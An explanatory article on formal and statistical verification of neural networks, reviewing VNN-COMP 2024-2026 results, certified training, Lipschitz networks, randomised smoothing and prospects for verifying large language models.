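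A small change to an image's pixels produces another image, but a small change to a text's embeddings generally doesn't produce another text, because only certain embeddings correspond to tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The input set in their GPT-2 test therefore contains only one real text, the original. Running the model once is enough to check that text, so the certificate is useful only if an attacker can alter the embeddings directly.

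Listing real texts quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Even a 20-word sentence with only eight acceptable synonyms per word has about 10^19 versions. Xie and Alanwar cover such combinations by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box. These boxes don't cover paraphrases that add, remove or reorder words.

These boxes also contain points that match no text, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. Ladner and Althoff took a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample and drew a box around the internal numbers produced by swaps such as "somebody" for "someone". They then searched the box for a point that would hide the autoencoder's biology features. They found one that removed all four from the top eight, but the search could choose any point in the box, so there may be no sentence that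 produces it.

In VNN-COMP's narrower safeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes sentence embeddings as input, not the much larger network that produces them. A proof shows that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region of embeddings, but not that every harmful rewording of a sentence falls inside that region.

It is also unclear which outputs should count as wrong. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, GPT-2 changed its most likely next token after 21% of single-word synonym swaps. A verifier would correctly find that the model is not robust in those cases, but many sentences have several good continuations, so a changed prediction is not necessarily an error. A proof about the next token also covers only the first token of a chatbot's answer, which may contain hundreds, each depending on those before it.

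Other properties need a formal description of the outputs to avoid. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which develops fairness certificates for language models, describes the usual final step as checking that the set of possible outputs does not overlap an unsafe set. For a sentiment classifier, the unsafe set is easy to define by comparing two scores. Nobody has an equivalent formula for "harmless", which depends on what the text means, who is asking and what they already know. Developers could train a second network to classify answers and define "harmless" by its output. The verifier would then have to bound both networks, and a proof would still not rule out harmful answers that the second network misclassifies as harmless.

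## How far verified networks have grown since 2017

The ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex checked in 2017 have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million, roughly 10,000 times as many. The winning verifier settled all 18 queries about it. But the VGGNet16 benchmark dates from 2022, and the 2025 competition lists no larger network either. Recent editions have mainly added more queries and more kinds of network.

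### How the competition works

Teams submit their verifiers to the organisers, who run them on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team picks one of three types of machine that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory. These options have been the same since at least 2024, so faster hardware can't explain the recent gains of a verifier that stayed on one type of machine.

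Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query. The limits for one benchmark should total at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026.

The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer cancels out 15 correct ones. The organisers scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100, then add up the scores. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so a team can't lose more than 100 points through errors on one benchmark.

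Usually nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. A false proof draws no penalty if no other verifier finds a counterexample.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes two rule changes. The organisers stopped giving bonus points for speed and split the benchmarks into two tracks. The regular track contains benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest.

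| Year | Verifiers | Regular benchmarks | Extended benchmarks | First three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 | 9 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |

### The 2026 results

The 24 benchmarks in the regular track gave a maximum score of 2,400.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Queries settled, out of 3,373 |
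|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
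| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries. Nearly a third of them came from the safeNLP benchmark, whose classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. On the other benchmarks its share was 91%. It left 209 queries open, 190 of them in five benchmarks, all of which test image classifiers.

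Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers and settled 98% as many queries as α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Most of its methods were already published, and its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result therefore mainly shows how quickly an AI agent can turn known methods into a competitive verifier. The developers also had expert knowledge, since Bak helps organise the competition and had already written nnenum.

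Konstantin Kaulen, another organiser, entered a basic verifier called SuperSimple as a baseline. It tries an adversarial attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. It settled 46% of the queries without a GPU. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

### Changes between 2025 and 2026

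α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the regular queries in 2025 and about the same share in 2026, when there were more benchmarks. Results on recurring benchmarks are more informative than these overall shares. The table combines figures from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with Ladner and colleagues' figures for 2026.

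| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | PyRAT, 2025 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 | 160 | 86 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 | 177 | 103 | 110 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 123 | 83 | 70 |
| YOLO, object detection | 72 | 61 | 66 | 40 | 50 |
| ml4acopf, power grids | 69 | 63 | 68 | 39 | 40 |
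| nn4sys, computer systems | 194 | 194 | 194 | 40 | 163 |

Small differences between the 2025 and 2026 results mean little, because some benchmarks use new queries each year. For example, several verifiers settled all 62 queries in an aircraft maintenance benchmark in both years, but found 23 false properties in 2025 and 17 in 2026. α,β-CROWN made its only large gain on CIFAR-100, and an easier set of images may explain part of it. It did not improve on the vision transformers, where the limit was 100 seconds per query in both years.

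PyRAT moved from the CPU machine to the 24 GB GPU machine between the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The ACAS Xu properties and networks are the same every year, so its times on them can be compared directly. One of the slower queries took 76 seconds in 2025 and 2 seconds in 2026. Start-up time accounts for only a few seconds of the difference, but software changes may also have helped.

ACAS Xu also allows comparison over the longest period. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds, and the fastest verifiers finish many of the queries in about two seconds.

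### Why parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters in a network largely determines how much arithmetic a verifier needs for each bound. The number of subproblems depends more on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, and how many neurons become unstable as a result. The next table orders some of the 2026 benchmarks by their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
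|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc, drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| MetaRoom, indoor images | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN, image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

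#### Few inputs

Each cGAN network generates a road image from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, then uses the image to estimate that distance. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The image has thousands of pixels, but they all depend on the same five inputs, each confined to a small range. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

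The vision transformers are about a thousandth the size of the largest cGAN network, but all 3,072 pixel values can vary by up to 1/255 of the full range. The transformers also contain attention layers, which multiply uncertain values together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers shrank the transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible. They also removed the images that a simple CROWN-like method could prove robust and those on which an attack succeeded, so the 62% that α,β-CROWN settled is a share of the difficult queries that remained.

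#### Small changes

MetaRoom's networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but some queries involve moving the camera by only a hundredth of a millimetre, which changes many pixels very slightly.

The drone controller has only 275 parameters, but the properties to be proved cover wide regions of the drone's possible states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them. PyRAT proved none, although it proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16, a network 500,000 times as large.

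In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all of the VGGNet16 queries, which range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel value in the image. Ladner and colleagues do not say how far each value could change, so it is hard to judge how strong these proofs are.

#### Unstable neurons

Neither report counts unstable neurons, but one benchmark changes their number directly. ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron's input h always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs h. The same value equals

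2 + ReLU(h − 2) − ReLU(2 − h),

and both of these new neurons are unstable. The network behaves exactly as before, but a verifier may now have to consider extra cases. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in the 2026 version, which mixes original and rewritten networks, while SuperSimple settled 52.

#### Counterexamples only

Some large networks appear in the results only because verifiers found counterexamples. α,β-CROWN settled all six queries in an aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, but all six properties were false. No verifier proved any property of the networks that recognise traffic signs in 2025 or 2026. Finding a counterexample often only requires running the network many times, so these results are weak evidence of how large a network can be while still allowing a proof.

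### Timeouts after certified training

The 2026 competition introduced a benchmark of six image classifiers trained with certified training, a method that makes robustness easier to prove. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone used more than 800 hours of computation.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
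|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

So many queries time out that it is unclear which network is better. In the first two rows, the wide network has a lower proven figure than the standard one. But if all the wide network's timed-out queries were robust, its true figure would be 74.6%, while the standard network's could be at most 72.6%.

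On CIFAR-10, queries that allowed larger pixel changes had fewer timeouts. These queries were run on different networks, each trained for the size of change its queries allowed. Training for larger changes probably leaves fewer unstable neurons but greatly reduces accuracy.

Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the competition, ten per network, including three that had timed out for each. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

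### Wrong answers

The organisers count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. In 2025 they published two sets of results, one requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

| Verifier | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
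| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Among the verifiers that joined in 2026, Agate had 955 errors, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, while Vibecheck, Bright and n2v had none. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

NeuralSAT's total includes 86 errors on safeNLP, where it had none in 2025. Both reports list the same version of the program. If that is correct, the errors probably came from the stricter check on counterexamples, not from false proofs. Without them, NeuralSAT would have scored about 89 on that benchmark and finished third, just ahead of PyRAT.

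#### Contradictory answers that both scored

The official 2025 ranking used the results without tolerance, which included many contradictions. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties, so at most 433 could be true, yet SobolBox received credit for proving 795. SobolBox's developer says its proofs are unsound because they rely on sampling.

NNV received credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, although α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29. That put NNV in first place on the benchmark and reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 67.9. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the high count. In 2026, NNV proved 93.

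The stricter 2026 check on counterexamples has one exception. If the network's output only just misses a violation, a proof and a counterexample for the same query both earn points. This seems to have happened at least once on a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, where α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51.

#### Benchmarks that test for errors

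In 2025, α,β-CROWN found the hidden counterexamples to all 50 properties in SoundnessBench. CORA reported 18 of these properties as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved. These false proofs counted as errors only in the results with tolerance.

The 2026 version of SoundnessBench had 60 queries. Five verifiers, including CORA, each proved 14 properties. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and made no errors. α,β-CROWN found 45 but made one error, which kept it from first place on the benchmark. NeuralSAT made eight errors. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed SoundnessBench, so α,β-CROWN's results on it are weaker evidence of reliability than the other verifiers' results.

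Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers because its creator built each network from a logical formula he had already solved. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 of its queries correctly.

The vision transformer benchmark has no such safeguard. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that false proofs are hard to detect here because the benchmark excludes images on which attacks succeeded. ACT's errors on other benchmarks are another reason for caution. In 2024, α,β-CROWN's developers found that Marabou had given unsound answers on this benchmark.

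### Tuning and saturated benchmarks

Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, adapt their method to the size of the network and its input, while NeuralSAT's developers say they use the same settings throughout. A tuned verifier may therefore do worse on a new network than its competition results suggest. The organisers want to reduce tuning in future editions.

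α,β-CROWN's developers also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This may favour their verifier, since they know these types of network well. On the other hand, they removed queries that CROWN could prove from at least three of the seven, which makes those benchmarks harder for everyone.

Many benchmarks are now too easy to measure progress among the best verifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and all but one query on each of four others. Nine verifiers settled all 60 queries about an aircraft taxiing controller. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 malware queries without splitting, which suggests that this benchmark no longer tests branch and bound. The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks that track progress from year to year.

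## Changing the network or the claim to make proofs easier

Thousands of robustness queries timed out in the 2026 competition's preparatory runs, even on networks that had undergone certified training, and ordinary networks are harder still to verify. Researchers therefore also train networks that are easier to verify, divide a proof into parts, or prove a weaker claim. Some of these approaches work on much larger models, but the guarantee may then apply to something other than the original model.

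### Certified training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct class falls relative to the others. Certified training calculates the loss from guaranteed limits on the scores, which makes tight bounds part of the goal. The simplest version uses IBP. For each training image, let mᵢ be the lowest margin that the intervals allow between the correct class and another class i. The loss is

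L_IBP = log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)).

This is never lower than the loss at the worst input in the set. Adversarial training instead runs an attack and uses the loss L_attack at the input it finds, which is never higher than the worst case. MTL-IBP mixes the two, with a weight α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give its loss as

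L = α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_attack.

In the small example, suppose the margin 2.5 − y is the difference between the scores of two classes. The interval bound y ≤ 4 gives a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70. The true worst margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. With α = 0.1 and an attack that finds the worst input, the mixed loss is 0.60. The mixture is not a valid upper limit on the worst-case loss, but it doesn't have to be, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

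Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

#### Why fewer neurons stay unstable

An interval's width at one layer depends on the widths in the previous layer and the sizes of the weights. An IBP loss therefore favours small weights, which keep intervals narrow, and narrow intervals are less likely to include zero. The loss also favours neurons that are off for the whole input set, because they output exactly zero and pass on no uncertainty.

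Training can also penalise unstable neurons directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* describes a 2026 method that bases the penalty on how far each neuron is from being stable. An earlier penalty of this kind reduced the number of unstable neurons and made mixed-integer verification considerably faster.

#### The price in accuracy

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared adversarial and certified training on the same seven-layer architecture. The certified networks were also trained to match the internal features of the adversarially trained ones. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with the proven share measured on the first 500 test images.

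| Largest pixel change | Training | Accuracy | Withstood attacks | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified networks are slightly easier to attack and less accurate, by 23 percentage points at 8/255. But a verifier can prove most of the robustness they have.

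The next table compares methods on the same dataset. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share proved robust. The last row shows the standard networks from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, and the other rows come from Melis and colleagues. AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues propose, combines IBP with imitating the output of an adversarially trained network.

| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
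|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% |
| Competition networks | 83.54%, 66.04% | 57.19%, 35.49% |

At 2/255, the competition network beats plain IBP by 16 points in accuracy and 10 in proven robustness. At 8/255, its accuracy is 9 points higher, but its proven robustness is almost the same. A faster verifier would not help much at 8/255. On De Palma's network, the verifier proved 35.52% of the full test set robust and attacks failed on 36.80%, so even a perfect verifier could add only 1.3 points.

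Published figures are also somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method gave worse combinations of accuracy and proven robustness. Comparing methods also takes a long time. Verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still performed best.

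Results are much worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma reached an average accuracy of 28.62%, with 14.12% of images proved robust to changes of 1/255. The proofs apply only to the networks that certified training produces, not to a more accurate network trained on the same data.

### Limiting how far a network can stretch a change

SortNet, the best method in the table at 8/255, limits how much any change to the input can grow as it passes through the network. If the margin can change by at most K times the distance the input moves, then a margin of m guarantees that the answer stays the same within a distance of m/K. Once K, a Lipschitz constant, is known, each certificate requires only one run of the network.

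In the small example, each of the two layers of weights stretches distances by at most √2, so K is 2. At the input (0, 0), y is 0, so the margin for the claim y ≤ 2.5 is 2.5 and the claim holds within a distance of 2.5/2 = 1.25. That distance is exact, since y reaches 2.5 at (1.25, 0), but it doesn't cover the corners of the input square, which are 1.41 away.

In deeper networks, multiplying the layers' limits usually gives a K that is far too large. Designers avoid this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances exactly. Training such matrices took a lot of computation, and most of these networks had 32 million parameters or fewer.

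*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces computation by updating each matrix with a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. With an approximation, each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. *LipNeXt* also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions.

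Hu and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters, roughly 7 to 14 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. They report up to 8% higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean radius of 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values, would alter each value by about 0.7/255.

These are strict guarantees about the network itself, so size alone does not prevent certification. But the method requires training a special architecture from scratch and excludes attention, which has no simple Lipschitz limit. More training data helps, but the amount needed grows quickly. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

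### Joining proofs about parts

Compositional verification replaces one large proof with several smaller ones. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies assume-guarantee reasoning, which in its simplest form has two steps:

1. Prove that one component satisfies a property P whenever an assumption A holds.
2. Prove that the rest of the system always makes A true.

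Together, these prove P for the whole system.

When a network is cut in two and each part is verified separately, the combined proof can be imprecise even if both proofs are exact. Suppose the small example is cut just before its ReLU neurons. The first proof guarantees that h1 and h2 each lie in [−2, 2]. If the second proof assumes only this, the highest possible y is 4, and the combined proof fails to show that y ≤ 2.5. This assumption allows h1 and h2 to both be 2, which cannot happen in the full network. If the second proof instead assumes |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2, which the first part also satisfies, it gives y ≤ 2.

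According to the 2018 paper, the main challenge is finding suitable assumptions. An assumption must preserve the important relationships between values but remain simple enough to prove. Duong and colleagues presented an assume-guarantee method for verifying neural networks at NeurIPS 2025. Ladner and Althoff's layer-by-layer proofs for language models do not yet combine into a single proof.

It is often easier to split a proof at the boundary between a network and the machine it controls, where only a few numbers pass from one to the other. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole machine and derives a narrower property of the network. A neural network verifier proves the narrower property, and a theorem prover shows that the machine is safe if the network has that property.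 Engineers write the network's property once, in a language called Vehicle, and its compiler turns the property into a training loss, queries for the verifier Marabou and code for a theorem prover.

If every part is proved and the assumptions match, the guarantee covers the entire original network. The safety of the whole machine also depends on whether the equations accurately describe its surroundings.

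### Guarantees from sampling

Getting a statistical guarantee requires only running the model, so the method doesn't limit the number of parameters. But either the guarantee has a small chance of being false, or it allows the model to fail on a small share of inputs.

#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one, whose answer is the original's most common answer when random noise is added to the input. To certify one input:

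1. Run the original classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Calculate a lower limit p on the true share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer. This limit may be wrong with probability at most α.
3. If p is above one half, certify the answer within a Euclidean distance of R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the share is p at the original input, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at any input a distance r away. This bound stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

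*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, with 100 samples to choose the answer and 10,000 to estimate its share. At these settings, a radius of 0.25 requires p to be at least 84.1%. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, p is 99.93% and the radius cannot exceed 0.80. Using 100,000 samples would raise that maximum only to 0.95. The error probability α applies to each image separately, so 10,000 certificates could include up to ten false ones on average.

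More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. HyCAS, which also uses smoothing noise, certified 32.7% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5, according to *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images was 72.3%.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original may still give a different answer after a tiny change to its input. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the smoothed version, which needs many runs for every answer. For a large model, 10,000 runs per certificate would take a lot of compute.

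#### Failure rates and conformal prediction

Sampling can also estimate how often a model fails. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, seek an estimate that is within ε of the true failure rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For independent samples, a standard formula gives a sufficient number:

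N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, about 38,000 samples are enough for a model of any size. Halving ε quadruples the number.

Such an estimate can miss rare failures. In the small example, the false claim y ≤ 1.99 fails on about 1/400 of the input square, well below an error of 0.01. The samples must also represent the situations that matter. Marzari and Marchesini study agents with memory and train a classifier to recognise realistic memory states, because many conceivable ones never occur in practice. Their estimate therefore also depends on the classifier.

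Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a user has 999 labelled examples not used in training and accepts an error rate of 1%. For each example, the user calculates an error score that measures how poorly the model rates the correct label, then takes the 990th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the method returns every label with an error score at or below the threshold. This set contains the correct label with probability at least 99%. The method requires running the model 999 times in advance and once for each new input.

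The guarantee applies to the original model at any size, but only on average and only if new inputs come from the same source as the 999 examples. It does not hold for inputs that an attacker chooses. A weak model may also return sets too large to be useful.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its answers, and a good explanation can shorten a proof. Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Testing every input would take 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. If the model attends mostly to the largest number, a proof can instead bound how much the other numbers interfere, which takes far fewer steps.

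Gross and colleagues developed such compact proofs in 2024 and tested them on small transformers that had learned this kind of task. The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy for the original model. The main difficulty is that real weights deviate slightly from any neat explanation. A short proof has to use a worst-case bound for each deviation, and these bounds add up.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks circuits, the parts of a model that appear to carry out one task. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, a solver could check the circuit directly over all 128 inputs.

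A model the size of GPT-2 small was too complex for this, so Somani rebuilt it in stages:

1. Train the model with attention and activation functions made of straight pieces.
2. Remove all 25 normalisation layers with further training, which barely increased the model's loss.
3. Replace an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by their identity and position.
4. Adjust only the weights that carry the program's result, leaving everything else fixed.

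The final circuit has three connections. Somani proved that it chooses the correct mark on all 1,280 listed prompts, even when each of its final internal numbers changes by up to 0.01. The complete check took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt, so building it for all of them would have taken about a week. Running the circuit on the prompts would also show that it chooses correctly, but not that it still does so under every change of up to 0.01.

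The proof covers the rebuilt circuit, not the model's original attention. Before Somani installed the program, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts with the two relevant attention heads removed, so it had another way to do the task. For a very similar task with brackets, the only circuit that passed its final test without errors used all 144 attention heads.

### Verifying something other than the large model

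In the small example, replacing the output with min(y, 2.5) guarantees that y ≤ 2.5 for any network. Similarly, a small verified controller could take control of a robot whenever a large model proposes an unsafe action. The large model needs no proof, but someone has to define "unsafe" precisely. A chatbot filter is harder to verify because "harmful" has no precise definition.

Guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends this approach to AI systems in general. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. They doubt that anyone can describe complex physical or social systems accurately enough, or collect enough data about their current state, to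 rule out the most serious harms.

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. Instead, a person would write a specification, and the network would write a program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker of about 300 lines of Python could confirm the proof. In November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded at this in 82% of cases with the language Dafny, 44% with Rust and 27% with Lean. These rates are a year old, and AI has since become much better at writing checkable proofs.

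However, someone still has to supply the specification, even if proof writing improves. Tegmark's approach suits software such as the messaging app Signal, which his team is verifying, because engineers can state much of what it should do. It is much less suited to image recognition or giving advice, which have no such specification. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code, but he supports this with a comparison between people and cats rather than with measurements. Even if he is right, the guarantee covers only the finished program, not the network that wrote it.

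## Whether verifiers can catch up with growing models

Most of the guarantees for very large models concern a specially designed network, a single layer or a probability. The case that verifiers will never reach frontier language models themselves rests on four premises:

1. Complete verification takes exponential time in the worst case.
2. Better hardware and methods bring constant speedups, or modest increases in the size of network a verifier can handle.
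3. Frontier models keep growing.
4. A useful proof has to cover the whole model.

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues contrast the networks used in verification competitions, which have up to a few million parameters, with language models that have hundreds of billions. They expect the computation needed for verification to rise exponentially on more realistic models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden behaviour built into a network's structure, puts the practical limit for verification at roughly 10 million parameters and calls all current language models effectively unverifiable.

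Outright dissent is harder to find. *BEAVER* (2025) notes the general view that language models are too large for sound verification to be feasible, but presents a verifier for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The verifier proves a different kind of claim, about the probability of a model's answers. Dolcetti and colleagues are also somewhat optimistic, because a model needs to be verified only once unless it changes.

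### How large the gap is

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so the best public evidence of model size comes from models with downloadable weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the largest, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain many subnetworks, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

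| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The growth rate depends heavily on the period and on whether one counts total or active parameters. Kimi K3, which the Kimi blog introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, almost seven times as many as Llama 3.1 had two years earlier. That is growth of about 2.6-fold a year, compared with about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-3. The number of active parameters is lower than it was in 2020.

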